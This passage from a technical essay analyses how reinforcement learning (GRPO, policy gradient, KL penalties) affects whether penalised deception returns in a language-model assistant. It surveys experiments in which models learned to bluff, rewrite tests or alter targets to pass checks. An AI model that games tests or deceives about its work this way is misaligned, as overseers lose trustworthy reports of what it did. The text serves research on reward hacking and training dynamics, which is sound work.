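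Creating reward differences artificially would not help. *Save Your Saturated Data* analyses the effect of adding invented zero-reward rollouts to a group in which every answer is correct, which gives the real rollouts positive advantages. In a group of sixteen honest reports and one invented failure, each honest report would get an advantage of +0.24. This would reinforce honesty without providing any information about deception.

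#### How fast GRPO would reverse

Because GRPO discards the size of the gap, the return does not have to take three times as long as the decline. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (Davis and Recht, 2025) shows that with very large groups, GRPO in effect maximizes the arcsine of √p, where p is the probability of the better-scoring response. In the two-response case, the log-odds then move at a rate of 2√(p(1 − p)) in the direction the reward favours. For smaller groups, Bay and Yearick give the average update as a sum over every possible division of the group.

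The table applies these formulas to the same drop from 5% to 0.033% and the return to 5%. The GRPO rows describe average updates and leave out the uneven timing of real samples.

| Method | Time to fall to 0.033% | Time to return to 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Exact softmax policy gradient | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| GRPO, groups of 16 | about 390 | about 390 |
| GRPO, very large groups | about 51 | about 51 |
| Exact natural policy gradient | 3.4 | 10 |

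GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, so a penalty three times as large as the later reward for deception does not delay deception's return any longer than a penalty equal to that reward would. Dr. GRPO skips this division, so it would keep the three-to-one ratio.

One deceptive report is rarely enough to bring deception back. With the step size of 0.25 from the earlier example, a group with one deceptive report raises the log-odds of deception by 1.94, which multiplies the odds by about seven. The rate would rise from 1.6 to about 11 in 100 million, and the next deceptive report would take another 35,000 steps on average. Each later wait would be about a seventh as long as the one before, so all the waits, including the first, would add up to about 280,000 steps. With a step size of 0.025, each deceptive report would raise the odds by only 21%, and the total would be about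 1.4 million steps.

An experiment in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) supports counting successes in this way. The researchers trained small language models from scratch on puzzle games in which a familiar tool usually opened a lock but sometimes had stopped working. Reinforcement learning then rewarded switching to another tool after repeated failures, which some models almost never did. Across 400 runs, the best predictor of whether a model learned to switch was the expected number of groups of attempts in which at least one attempt switched and won. Models had a 10% chance of learning to switch with about 10 such groups, 50% with 35 and 90% with 80.

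When the switch appeared in at most one of 232 relevant decisions in the training games, none of 90 runs learned it. With four or eight times as much training, 15 of 20 runs at the one-in-232 level learned it. The reward and the type of model had not changed, so the earlier runs had failed because they had too few successful samples.

If the threshold of 35 groups applied to the reporting assistant, deception with a starting rate of 0.033% would need about 410 steps to have an even chance of returning, compared with 12 steps for the first deceptive report. However, the threshold is specific to the puzzle and the training settings. For example, dividing advantages by the standard deviation raised it by about half.

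### How the assumptions bias the result

The two-response calculation assumes one prompt, only two responses and no parameters shared between prompts. Each assumption affects how long honesty appears to last.

In real training, the deception rate differs between prompts, and the wait for the first deceptive rollout depends on the average rate. If the rate is 1.6 in 100 million on 999 out of 1,000 prompts but 1% on the remaining one, the average is about one in 100,000, and the first deceptive rollout appears after about 390 steps instead of 240,000. A calculation based on a typical prompt can therefore greatly overstate how long deception stays absent from the whole training set.

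For any particular prompt, however, the calculation underestimates the wait, because it assumes that prompt gets all 256 rollouts at every step. If training instead cycles through 10,000 prompts, sixteen at a time, each prompt gets sixteen rollouts every 625 steps. If 0.033% of rollouts are deceptive, the average wait for a deceptive report on a given prompt grows from 12 steps to about 118,000, unless learning on other prompts shortens it.

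Assuming only two responses mostly makes deception's return look too easy. Real honest reports differ in quality, and those differences compete with the reward for deception. If five of the fifteen honest reports score 0.5, five score 1.0 and five score 1.5, the advantage of the deceptive report falls from 3.87 to 1.13, and the five best honest reports get the same advantage.

Poor responses can even make deception rarer while it has the highest reward. Mei and colleagues give an example with three responses whose rewards are 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. If the policy starts with probabilities of 1%, 5% and 94%, it first moves towards the second-best response, which is more common than the best one and has a reward far above the average. Mei and Osband (2026), in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, report that exact softmax policy gradient then needs more than 7,000 iterations to escape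 from the second-best response. If the first two probabilities are swapped, the policy gets close to the optimum within 100 iterations.

The same mechanism applies when an assistant is already almost always honest. Suppose a third kind of report is honest but useless and scores 0. These reports lower the average score, which gives the ordinary honest report a positive advantage. Under Mei and Osband's condition, deception gains on the ordinary honest report only if it is at least as common as the useless reports. Otherwise, its log-odds against the ordinary report continue to fall, even when the gradient is exact and deception earns a higher reward.

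Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues observed a similar decline. In the runs that failed to learn the rare switch, training reduced the model's small probability of making it by between a quarter and a half, because the familiar tool kept earning rewards. The waiting-time formula assumes that p stays fixed, so it would underestimate the wait here. Mild exaggeration that earns slightly more reward than honesty would shorten the wait, since it could lead the model towards deception in small steps.

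Treating each prompt separately usually makes honesty look too durable, because a language model uses the same parameters for every prompt, and what it learns on one can change its behaviour on others. In one of the puzzle runs, training never sampled the alternative tool for one of the nine rules, yet the probability of switching to it for that rule rose by 93 percentage points. Of 210 runs, 138 learned to switch for none of the rules, 53 for all nine, and only 19 for some. If deception spreads in the same way, a few rewarded deceptive reports on unusual prompts could make the model deceptive on prompts where it had never sampled deception.

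Sharing parameters across prompts can also prolong honesty, because training that favours plain, accurate reports on some prompts may make deception less likely on others. If deception earns more reward than honesty on some prompts but not on others, the updates can conflict. Mei and Osband construct such a case. Their modified policy gradient reaches the best policy when each situation has its own parameters, but it can get stuck at a worse one when situations share them.

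## Is the persistence permanent or only slow?

Once deception earns more reward than honesty, training should eventually move away from complete honesty. Researchers have proved this for simple forms of policy gradient, but their proofs don't rule out an extremely long wait. Some related algorithms can settle permanently on a suboptimal policy.

### The case for "only slow"

In their 2020 work on exact gradients, Mei and colleagues proved that softmax policy gradient reaches the best policy from any starting point. For rewards between 0 and 1 and a step size of 0.4, the average reward after t updates falls short of the maximum by at most

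1 ÷ (c² × t)

where c is the lowest probability that the best response has at any point in training. Mathematicians write this rate as O(1/t), because the shortfall shrinks at least as fast as a constant divided by t. The proof shows that c always stays above zero, so no honest policy can last for ever once deception pays more.

The guarantee is weak for a response that has become rare. If the penalty has reduced deception to 0.033%, 1 ÷ c² is about 9 million. An honest policy initially falls short by only 0.5, so the bound adds no information until about 18 million updates have passed. In the exact solution for two responses, deception reaches 50% much sooner, after about 7,600 updates of the same size.

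Training relies on samples, so it could in principle never sample deception. *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (Mei, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) proved that ordinary softmax policy gradient samples every response infinitely often. In the algorithm's basic form, each honest sample makes honesty more likely, but only by an amount proportional to the probability of all other responses. The updates therefore shrink as honesty approaches certainty, and the probability of any other response falls no faster than 1/t, where t is the number of updates. This is slow enough to guarantee infinitely many samples of each response, because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. *Small steps no more* (2025) extends the convergence proof to any constant step size, provided that no two responses have exactly the same average reward.

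"Infinitely often" can still mean very rarely. Suppose the chance of deception is 5% on the first rollout, 5% ÷ 2 on the second, 5% ÷ 3 on the third, and so on. Deception is certain to appear eventually, but there is a 49% chance that it will not appear in the first million rollouts.

### Self-trapping

As the earlier example of useless reports showed, responses that score worse than honest ones can make honesty last longer. Suppose that 1% of an assistant's reports are garbled and score 0, 0.033% are deceptive, and the rest are honest. The average reward is then about 0.990, which gives an honest report an advantage of +0.01 and a deceptive one an advantage of +0.51. With exact gradients, each response's logit rises at a rate equal to its probability times its advantage, which is 0.0097 for honest reports and 0.00017 for deceptive ones. The honest logit rises about 58 times as fast, even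 though deception has an advantage about fifty times as large.

Mei and Osband call this effect self-trapping. It weakens as training removes the garbled reports, which keep honesty above the average. In this example, deception first falls to about 0.0035%, a tenth of its starting rate, and begins to recover only when garbled reports are equally rare. Deception takes more than 60,000 units of time to return to 5%, compared with 3,000 if no reports are garbled.

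For three responses, the best one gains on an almost certain second-best one only if

p(best) ÷ p(worst) ≥ (r(second) − r(worst)) ÷ (2 × (r(best) − r(second)))

where r is the reward. The right-hand side is 1 for the assistant. In the earlier example with rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1, it is 4, so the best response has to be four times as common as the worst. The starting ratio there was only about 0.01, which is why the escape took more than 7,000 iterations.

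The formula also shows that the trap is larger when deception earns only slightly more reward than honesty. If the difference were only 0.05, deception would have to be ten times as common as garbled reports before its share began to grow. Mei and Osband varied the gap between the two best responses from 0.5 down to 0.01 in a simulation. The escape time grew more than proportionally as the gap shrank.

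Convergence can be far slower in tasks that involve many successive decisions. In *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, Li, Wei and colleagues (2021) constructed problems in which the number of updates grows as the number of possible situations raised to a power, even with exact gradients and a favourable starting policy. That power grows exponentially with how far ahead the rewards matter. So even if training is proven to converge, honesty could outlast any training run a developer could afford.

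### Lock-in by sampling

Softmax policy gradient always escapes eventually when it uses exact gradients, but some algorithms that learn from samples do not. *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (Mei, Dai and colleagues, 2021) explains the difference using the committal rate, which measures how aggressively an algorithm reacts to its own samples.

An algorithm's committal rate for honesty is the largest α for which the combined probability of all other responses would fall at least as fast as 1/t^α if the algorithm sampled only honest responses from some point on. An algorithm can be certain of reaching the best policy only if its committal rate for every response worse than the best one is at most 1.

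Ordinary softmax policy gradient has a committal rate of 1. Natural policy gradient has an infinite rate when it estimates rewards from samples, because the probability of the alternatives then falls exponentially. Suppose the chance of a deceptive rollout starts at 5% and halves after every honest one. These chances add up to only 10%, so there is about a 90% chance that deception never appears, however long training continues. In those runs the policy stays honest permanently, even though deception would earn more reward, because deception became too unlikely before it was ever sampled.

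Natural policy gradient was the faster method when gradients were exact. Mei and colleagues (2021) prove that a broad class of algorithms must trade speed against reliability. Without outside information about which response is best, an algorithm can either reach the best policy with certainty, at a rate no faster than 1/t, or converge faster with some chance of settling on the wrong response. Runs of a faster algorithm can therefore end differently even when the rewards and the starting model are identical.

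#### Does GRPO lock in honesty?

Natural policy gradient locks in a response because it reinforces every sample according to its raw score. An honest report that earns 1.0 becomes more likely even if 1.0 is no better than average. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) proves that natural policy gradient reaches the best policy with certainty if it subtracts the policy's average reward from each score and uses suitable step sizes. *Beyond variance reduction* (2020) gives an example with three responses in which subtracting one quantity can lead permanently to a worse policy, while subtracting another guarantees the best policy.

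Because GRPO subtracts the group's average, equally scored honest reports cause no update, and GRPO's committal rate is zero. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) proves that a policy which always gives the same answer can never leave that state under GRPO, for the same reason. But a softmax with finite logits gives every response some probability, so a policy can approach that state without reaching it. In the two-response case, GRPO leaves deception rare without making it any rarer, and honesty lasts a long time but not for ever. (A sampler that discards the least likely tokens would be an exception, because it can reduce the probability of deception to exactly zero.)

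In a run of limited length, it may make no practical difference whether the persistence is permanent or only slow. *Why Sample What You Can Enumerate?* (2026) examines GRPO on a task in which a model chooses tools for questions about genomics. During training, the share of groups with identical rewards rose from 66.9% to 80.0%, while entropy fell to less than a third of its initial value. On 6.7% of all questions, the policy was wrong and its groups gave no signal, although one of the available choices would have corrected the error. An alternative method that scored every choice kept its signal on such questions.

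### How a KL penalty can store past rewards

With a KL penalty, the best policy depends on the reference model as well as on the reward. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) sets out the standard derivation. For a single prompt, training maximizes

sum of π(y) × R(y) − β × sum of π(y) × ln(π(y) ÷ π_ref(y))

where π(y) is the probability of response y, R(y) is its reward and π_ref(y) is its probability under the reference model. The probabilities must add up to one, so at the maximum the derivative with respect to π(y) has the same value for every response:

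R(y) − β × (ln(π(y) ÷ π_ref(y)) + 1) = constant

Solving for π(y) shows that the best policy is proportional to

π_ref(y) × exp(R(y) ÷ β)

*Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) points out that this is the Boltzmann distribution of statistical physics, with β as the temperature. *Advantage Matching* (2026) adds that the objective is strictly concave in the policy, so it has a single peak. The formula contains only the present reward. As long as the reference stays the same, past penalties can therefore delay the policy's arrival at the peak but cannot move the peak.

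If the model can give only two responses, one deceptive and one honest, its optimal odds of deceiving are the reference model's odds multiplied by exp(D ÷ β), where D is the reward for deceiving minus the reward for honesty. Without the penalty, D is 0.5, so with β at 0.1 the optimal odds are exp(5), or about 148, times the reference odds.

| Reference model | Reward gap | Deception rate of the best policy |
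|---|---|---|
| Original model, 5% deceptive | −1.5 | 1.6 in 100 million |
| Original model, 5% deceptive | +0.5 | 89% |
| Reset to a model that deceives 0.033% of the time | +0.5 | 4.7% |
| Reset to the best policy under the penalty | +0.5 | 2.4 in a million |

After the penalty is removed, almost complete honesty is far from optimal if the developer keeps the original reference, but optimal if the developer resets the reference to the best policy under the penalty. Better exploration would not bring deception back after such a reset, because the KL term would subtract more than the extra 0.5 reward that deception earns. The third row is more realistic than the fourth, since making deception as rare as 1.6 in 100 million would be difficult with sampled training.

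If each round of training reaches its best policy and then makes it the new reference, the effects of past rewards accumulate, and each round adds D ÷ β to the log-odds of deception. One round with the penalty subtracts 15, and each round without it adds 5. The best policy's deception rate is therefore back at 5% after three rounds without the penalty and reaches 89% after four. The iterative GRPO of *DeepSeekMath* resets its reference this way, so it could keep honesty in place for several rounds but not indefinitely.

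#### Why the original reference may not restore deception

An unchanged reference might seem to protect against the disappearance of a behaviour, because it pulls an honest model back towards deceiving 5% of the time. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, show that this pull fades together with the effect of the reward. In the two-response case, the log-odds of deception change at the rate

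2p(1 − p) × (D − β × (log-odds − reference log-odds))

When p is 0.033%, the KL part of the second factor is about +0.51, slightly more than the reward gap of +0.5, so it doubles the speed at which deception begins to return. The return is still very slow because p(1 − p) is only 0.00033.

The pull toward the reference would not fade if the KL penalty measured the divergence in the opposite direction, from the reference to the policy. With β at 0.1, it would keep deception at about 0.3% even while the deception penalty was in force. Training steps would then average almost one deceptive report each, so the policy would encounter the new reward almost at once.

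Che and colleagues trained language models that could either answer a question or abstain. The penalty for wrong answers was so large that answering everything lost points on average. A 1.5-billion-parameter model almost stopped answering within ten steps, even on questions it got right at least 94% of the time when forced to answer. It had not recovered by step 8,000 in any of three runs. In a single run, a 7-billion-parameter model stopped answering just as quickly and stayed that way for about 6,000 steps. It recovered between steps 6,300 and 7,900, and by the end it almost always answered the typical question that it could reliably get right. A developer who ended that run at step 6,000 could reasonably have concluded that the change was permanent.

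### Which kinds of persistence are hysteresis?

In the broad sense used so far, hysteresis includes any delay between reversing a change in reward and the behaviour changing back. A stricter sense covers only effects that remain however long one waits, such as the magnetism iron keeps after a magnetic field is removed. Slow recovery is hysteresis only in the broad sense, because enough training brings deception back.

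The clearest case of strict hysteresis requires two or more policies that no further training can improve. Suppose the task grader caps every score at 1.0, so an honest report and a deceptive one earn exactly the same once the deception penalty is removed. Without a KL penalty, every mixture of the two is equally good.

*Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) shows that GRPO favors whichever of several equally rewarded responses is already most common. Each gets the same advantage, which is positive when other responses in the group fail, but the most common one collects most of the reinforcement, so its lead keeps growing. The same reward would therefore make a model more firmly honest if the penalty had already made it honest, but more firmly deceptive if it mostly deceived and had never been penalized.

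Xu (2025) proves in *The Policy Cliff* that when several responses are equally good, a tiny change in reward can make the best policy jump from one to another. If deception earned even 0.01 more reward than honesty, honesty would no longer be optimal, and its persistence would only reflect slow recovery. Xu also proves that an entropy bonus, which rewards a policy for randomness, makes the change in policy gradual.

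| Kind of persistence | Why the model stays honest | Whether further training ends it | Hysteresis? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow recovery | Updates towards deception are small or rare | Yes, eventually | In the broad sense |
| Lock-in by sampling | The algorithm became certain of honesty before trying deception | Possibly never | In the strict sense, but chance decides whether it happens |
| True multiple optima | Honesty earns as much as deception | No | In the strict sense |
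| Reset reference | The KL cost of deception exceeds its extra reward | Only after further resets | In the strict sense while the reference stays fixed |

The persistence is best described as slow recovery when GRPO trains the assistant with a reward gap of +0.5 and either the original reference or no KL penalty. The gap rules out a tie, and subtracting the group average prevents the lock-in that affects natural policy gradient.

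### When prompts share parameters

The convergence proofs assume that each prompt has its own logits. Che and colleagues prove that their models would not have collapsed under that assumption, because every prompt would have settled at its own optimum. But the models share parameters across prompts, so the pressure to abstain on hard questions spread to easy ones. When the researchers removed the reward signal from the hard questions and changed nothing else, the model kept answering the easy ones in all three runs.

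Honesty could spread in the same way. Suppose the developer removes the check on the assistant's log for half of its tasks and keeps it for the other half. Deception then earns 0.5 more reward than honesty on the unchecked tasks and 1.5 less on the checked ones, an average of 0.5 less. If the model cannot distinguish the two kinds of task, it earns the most reward on average by being honest on all of them. It would stay honest as long as the remaining checks continued, but it might start to deceive if it learned to recognize the unchecked tasks.

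Prompts that drop out of training are another special case. If each prompt has its own logits, a dropped prompt gets no gradient, and Mei and colleagues' 2020 paper gives an example in which the policy on such a prompt stays suboptimal forever. If prompts share parameters, training on other prompts can still change the policy on the dropped one.

Policy gradient can still get stuck near a worse policy when the policy shares parameters across inputs. Mei and Osband trained a small neural network to give every handwritten digit the same wrong label for between 1 and 10,000 steps, then rewarded correct labels for 10,000 steps. With ordinary policy gradient, the longer the network had trained on the wrong label, the more errors it made at the end. By analogy, a long deception penalty could delay the return of deception more than a short one would. However, the first phase trained the network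 directly on the wrong label, which can make other responses much rarer than a penalty on sampled rollouts can.

### Does reward history change the speed of later learning?

In the mechanisms described so far, a model's history affects its future through the probabilities it left behind or through a reset reference. That history could also change how quickly the model learns, even if its behaviour looks the same.

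In *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity*, Schulz (2026) tested whether a model's control over its rewards affects how fast it learns later. The experiment used pairs of identical copies of a 0.6-billion-parameter model. Both copies played a game with two turns, choosing A or B on each. One copy usually earned a reward for choosing B and then A. Its twin received the same rewards in the same order, whatever it chose. After 64 updates, Schulz trained both copies on a new version of the game with different answer tokens. The copy whose rewards had depended on its own answers learned faster in all eight pairs, by an average of 4 percentage points of expected reward.

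The two copies had practised different answers, which could explain part of the difference in how fast they learned. In a second experiment, both copies therefore trained on the same prewritten answers and received the same number of rewards. The copy whose rewards depended on the answers again learned faster. Copies that had received no rewards learned about as fast as the copies without control over their rewards in the first experiment, so the difference arose mostly because control sped up learning, not because the lack of it slowed learning down.

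A deception penalty also depends on what the model writes. If Schulz's result carries over, experience of the penalty could help the model adapt to the new reward and so shorten its period of honesty. But Schulz did not test penalties or deception, and the games were much simpler than writing a report.

Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues found no clear effect of earlier training in their puzzle games. They gave a second round of training to 30 models that had failed to learn the rare switch to another tool, and 21 learned it. Nine out of 10 learned it when starting from the original model, a difference that could be due to chance. A full run of rewards for the familiar tool therefore did little lasting harm to the models' ability to learn the alternative.

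Ordinary tests of behaviour may not reveal how fast a model will learn from new training. In some of Schulz's tests, the copies that learned faster began with worse scores than their twins. But before the new training began, a simplified linear model of each copy, calculated from its weights, predicted which twin would learn faster. Two assistants with equally honest records could likewise need very different amounts of rewarded deception before they became deceptive.

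## What do experiments on language models show?

A direct test would penalize lying, flattery or cheating until the behaviour stopped, then remove the penalty and continue training on the same task. Published experiments with exactly this sequence are hard to find. The closest ones reverse a reward that had favoured honesty. Others make a behaviour rare by different means and then reward it. Still others train models on tasks that reward cheating and record which models learn to cheat.

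### Reversing a reward that favoured honesty

In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) gave a 3-billion-parameter model some facts and rules and asked whether a certain conclusion followed from them. When it did not, the honest answer was to say so and list everything that did follow. This answer earned a reward r only if a checker found the list correct. The model could also bluff by claiming, without proof, that the conclusion followed, which always earned a reward b.

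If the model's lists are correct with probability p, an honest answer earns an average reward of pr, and the reward gap is b − pr. Bluffing earns more when pr is less than b.

Bluffs in this task fit the definition of a deceptive response because the models had information indicating that their claims were false. Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a simple classifier to the model's internal activations before reinforcement learning, then applied it unchanged to ten models that had learned to bluff. Given one conclusion that followed and one that did not, the classifier still ranked the two correctly 92–99% of the time.

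In one set of runs, the researchers trained the model for 100 steps without rewarding bluffs, then rewarded bluffs for another 100 steps. Each row of the table shows a single run.

| Average honest reward ÷ reward for a bluff | Honesty before the change | Honesty 100 steps later |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 99% | 0% |
| 0.90 | 99% | 49% |
| 1.10 | 99% | 95% |
| 1.60 | 99% | 99% |

Honesty did not last after the reward changed to favor bluffing. GRPO compares responses within a group, so rewarding honesty but not bluffs works much like penalizing bluffs, and later rewarding bluffs works much like removing that penalty. But the model was about 99% honest before any reinforcement learning, so the first phase had little bluffing to suppress. The scores also count only the model's most likely answer to each problem, so a model that bluffed in 30% of its samples on every problem could still score 100%.

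Another run began with 100 steps in which honesty earned three times as much reward as bluffing. The researchers rewarded honest answers at random during this phase, so training did not improve the lists. They then lowered the relative reward for honesty until bluffs earned about 7% more, and introduced the checker. Honesty fell from at least 98% to 29% by step 80, then rose to 83% by step 100. It recovered because the checker rewarded only correct lists and the model's success rate rose from 76% to 85%, which was enough to make honesty earn more than bluffing again.

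When the checker was in place from the beginning, the success rate had reached 87% by the time of the cut. Honesty still earned about 6% more reward than bluffing, and honesty stayed between 89% and 99%. The sampled answers show more change than these scores. In the first ten steps after the cut, bluffs made up 0% of roughly 2,500 answers to problems where bluffing was possible. Their share rose to 0.8% over the next ten steps and to about 8% between steps 21 and 60, then declined.

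A deceptive answer can therefore reappear soon after thousands of samples without it. One possible reason is that "it follows" is the correct answer to other problems in the training set, and rewarding it there can also make it more likely where it is false. Bottman and Oblomkov measured this effect before reinforcement learning and found that an update on one kind of problem shifted the answer on the other kind almost as much.

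These runs are poor tests of exploration collapse, because the models never stopped sampling bluffs for long. They do show that honesty learned under one reward can disappear within 100 steps under another. By contrast, the models that Che and colleagues trained to abstain went thousands of steps without returning to an answer that would have earned a higher reward.

Bottman and Oblomkov also saw a higher-reward response recover slowly after it had become uncommon. In three runs on problems with longer proofs, bluffing earned slightly more reward at first, and honesty fell to between 4% and 15% by step 40. By then the lists had improved enough that honest answers earned more than bluffs. After another 120 steps, honesty had recovered only to between 20% and 47%. A deceptive response that had become rare would face the same difficulty.

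The value of pr ÷ b at which honesty starts to collapse depends on the algorithm. These runs used GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation. Bottman and Oblomkov calculate that, with the division, honesty would hold on the shorter problems until pr ÷ b fell to about 0.77, because groups in which every honest list is correct would get more weight. They did not test this. Chance also matters near the threshold. In two runs at a ratio of 0.93 that differed only in their random seed, honesty was similar for the first 30 steps but ended at 76% in one and 35% in the other. A single run of penalty removal could therefore be misleading.

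Models can also lose good behaviour that came from training on written rules of character. In *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), models trained this way initially rarely cheated on a programming benchmark whose tests can be passed only by violating its instructions. After reinforcement learning on tasks with deliberate loopholes, a model whose rules had been assigned without justification cheated 52% of the time, and one whose rules were grounded in values cheated 13% of the time. After ordinary reinforcement learning on code, the rates were 0.5% and 6.4% respectively. The kind of character training may therefore affect how much good behaviour survives, but neither kind prevented the model from learning to cheat.

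### How rare must a behaviour be?

If exploration collapse explains lasting honesty, a model should fail to learn a rewarded behaviour when its coverage is low enough, whatever the cause. Clay and colleagues tested this by changing coverage directly. Alongside the unmodified models in their film quotation experiment, they made two altered copies of each. Supervised training (learning from fixed text instead of rewards) made the quotation more common in one copy and, in the other, so rare that it did not appear in 10,000 samples. Every copy then received the same reinforcement learning, with a sparse reward given only for the whole quotation.

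| Model | Coverage raised | Unmodified | Coverage suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 42.8% → 100% | 0.00% → 0.00% | 0.00% → 0.00% |
| Qwen2-7B | 28.75% → 99.6% | 3.52% → 99.9% | 0.00% → 0.00% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 14.04% → 98.7% | 0.48% → 10.0% | 0.00% → 0.00% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 7.96% → 92.5% | 0.31% → 0.71% | 0.00% → 0.00% |

The suppressed quotation stayed at 0.00% in all four models. Qwen2-7B gives the clearest comparison, because the unmodified model learned the quotation almost perfectly under the same reward. The two failures of Qwen3-8B look identical, although one copy had been trained away from the quotation and the other had never produced it, so the reinforcement learning result does not show why the behaviour was missing.

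This is the strongest evidence that a suppressed behaviour can stay absent while training rewards it, but supervised training caused the suppression, not a penalty. Supervised training works on stored text, so it can keep lowering the quotation's probability long after the model has stopped producing it, which a penalty on sampled responses cannot do. The quotation may therefore have become far less likely than a penalty could make deception.

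A measured rate of 0.00%, even from a large evaluation, also cannot establish that training will never sample a deceptive response. Zero occurrences in 10,000 samples are compatible with any probability up to about 0.03%. At about that rate, the reporting assistant would produce a deceptive report roughly every dozen training steps.

The smaller model started at 0.48% and reached only 10%, which is an ambiguous result. Clay and colleagues treat it as a failure of exploration, but the final rate was higher than the 3.52% at which Qwen2-7B started before learning the quotation. Qwen2-7B made little progress for about 40 steps before its rate rose quickly, and the smaller model might have done the same with further training.

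No single starting rate guarantees success either. Clay and colleagues repeated the experiment with a competition mathematics problem and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which initially answered correctly in 3.92% of 128 samples. The model reached only 10.2% when it got credit solely for the final answer, but 92.2% when it also got partial credit for intermediate steps.

The suppressed copy never gave the correct answer to this problem, even with partial credit, but its average reward rose to about 0.6, the maximum for a response without the correct answer. It had learned nearly everything that training rewarded except the one output that earlier training had suppressed. A deception penalty could have a similar result if it eliminated outright false claims and later training rewarded exaggerations that fell just short of them.

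#### Counting groups instead of samples

The total number of samples is a poor measure of how much a model has explored. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues found that models needed about 35 successful groups for an even chance of learning a rare action. They varied the group size while keeping the total at 102,400 attempts. Nine out of ten runs learned the action with groups of 4 or 16, but only one in ten did with groups of 256. The models found the action about as often in both cases, but with larger groups, many of the successes fell in the same group. A second success in a group adds little, because the first has already pushed the model in the right direction.

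Repeating problems helped for the same reason. One of ten runs learned the action when trained on 400 problems once, and all ten learned it when trained on the same problems eight times. Each repetition gives a new group and another chance to find a success.

If this holds for deception, a run with large groups on few prompts would stay honest longer after the penalty is removed than a run that spreads the same number of rollouts over many small groups. The count predicted learning in another 910 runs with different training settings and models of 1.3 to 85 million parameters, although the number of groups needed changed.

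### A small amount of cheating in the data

The experiments with quotations and puzzles show that coverage matters for arbitrary behaviours. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) studied a behaviour closer to deception. Their models had to combine several numbers into an expression equal to a target. One file contained the numbers, the target and a space for the expression, and another contained a test. A model could edit both files, so it could pass without solving the puzzle, either by changing the target or by rewriting the test to accept anything.

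Training rewarded the model for passing the test and for correct formatting. The researchers separately checked whether it had solved the original puzzle, and counted a passed test with an unsolved puzzle as cheating. A reader who relies on the test result will believe that the model solved the puzzle. But such cheating is not always deception, since a reader who inspects the files can see the change.

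Six of eight models, with between 3 and 8 billion parameters, never learned to cheat during reinforcement learning, although cheating would have earned reward. Instead, they got better at solving the puzzle. A developer might have concluded that they had an honest disposition.

Khalifa and colleagues then fine-tuned models on about 15,600 solutions written by o4-mini, a stronger model from OpenAI. They had kept every solution that passed the test, and fewer than 200 of them (about 1.2%) were cheats. After fine-tuning, the models' cheating rates were still close to zero. But several models learned to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and the cheating rates of two, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, peaked at 80–90%. When the researchers removed the cheating examples before fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, its cheating rate stayed near zero throughout.

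Counting cheating responses before reinforcement learning would have shown little difference between the models that later cheated and those that did not. The difference appeared only once training could reward cheating. This fits the idea that a model will learn to cheat if its initial probability of cheating is low but sufficient, and will otherwise stay honest.

Khalifa and colleagues strengthened the case by varying the share of cheating examples in datasets of 2,000 solutions. All three models tested started cheating earlier with shares of 10% and 20% than with 5%. Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-Coder-3B also ended up cheating more often at the higher shares, about 45–52% of the time, compared with 19% and 40% at the 5% share. Llama-3.2-3B eventually cheated about 80% of the time at every share. With the larger dataset, it had stayed below 20%, even though that dataset contained nearly twice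 as many cheating examples as the 5% dataset. The proportion of cheating examples therefore seems to matter more than their number, at least for small models.

The examples also affected how the models cheated. When Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct cheated after fine-tuning, it almost always rewrote the test, as o4-mini had done. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which learned to cheat from reinforcement learning alone, always changed the target. One would expect this pattern if reinforcement learning amplifies whichever kind of cheating a model already produces.

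#### The exception of Llama3.1-8B

Llama3.1-8B fits this explanation less easily. Its cheating rate stayed near zero even after fine-tuning on the data with cheating examples, and Khalifa and colleagues suggest that differences in its earlier training may be responsible. The near-zero rate is consistent with two possibilities. The fine-tuning might have left cheating too rare for reinforcement learning to reinforce, or the model might have sampled some cheating without becoming more likely to cheat, which would count against exploration collapse.

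Besides raising the probability of cheating, the examples could also have taught the model that cheating is acceptable in this kind of task, because they counted cheating as success. The experiment cannot separate these two effects, since the same examples would have produced both.

### When honest work earns the reward

Whether a model learns to cheat also depends on the task. Qwen3-4B was one of the six models that did not learn to cheat on the number puzzles. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, trained the same model on programming problems where it could replace the tests with its own. On hard problems, it learned to cheat in all ten runs without being shown any examples of cheating. Its honesty on the number puzzles therefore did not come from a general disposition to be honest.

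When Wong and colleagues included easier problems, only 60% of runs cheated, and cheating began about 70 steps later on average. Before training, the model could solve about 20% of the hard set and 49% of the easier set. The researchers suggest that getting more answers right reinforces honest work and holds back cheating.

GRPO's arithmetic supports this. Suppose that one response in a group of sixteen cheats and the other fifteen are honest attempts. Passing the tests earns 3.0 whether the model solves the problem or cheats. If we ignore a small reward for code that merely runs, the formula for two reward values gives these results:

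| Honest attempts that pass | Advantage of the cheating response |
|---|---|
| 3 of 15, about as on the hard set | 1.73 |
| 7 of 15, about as on the easier set | 1.00 |
| 15 of 15 | 0 |

Each correct honest response gets the same advantage as the cheating one. On the easier set, training therefore reinforces about seven honest successes for every cheat, compared with three on the hard set. If the model solves the problem every time, cheating earns no extra reward, and more exploration would not make cheating more common.

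Easier problems thus reduce both a model's incentive to cheat and its chance of discovering how. A developer who removes a deception penalty could have the same difficulty telling these two effects apart. If the assistant has become good enough to finish most of its tasks, an honest report may earn as much reward as a deceptive one. Its honesty would then last because deception no longer earned more, even if training still sampled deceptive reports regularly.

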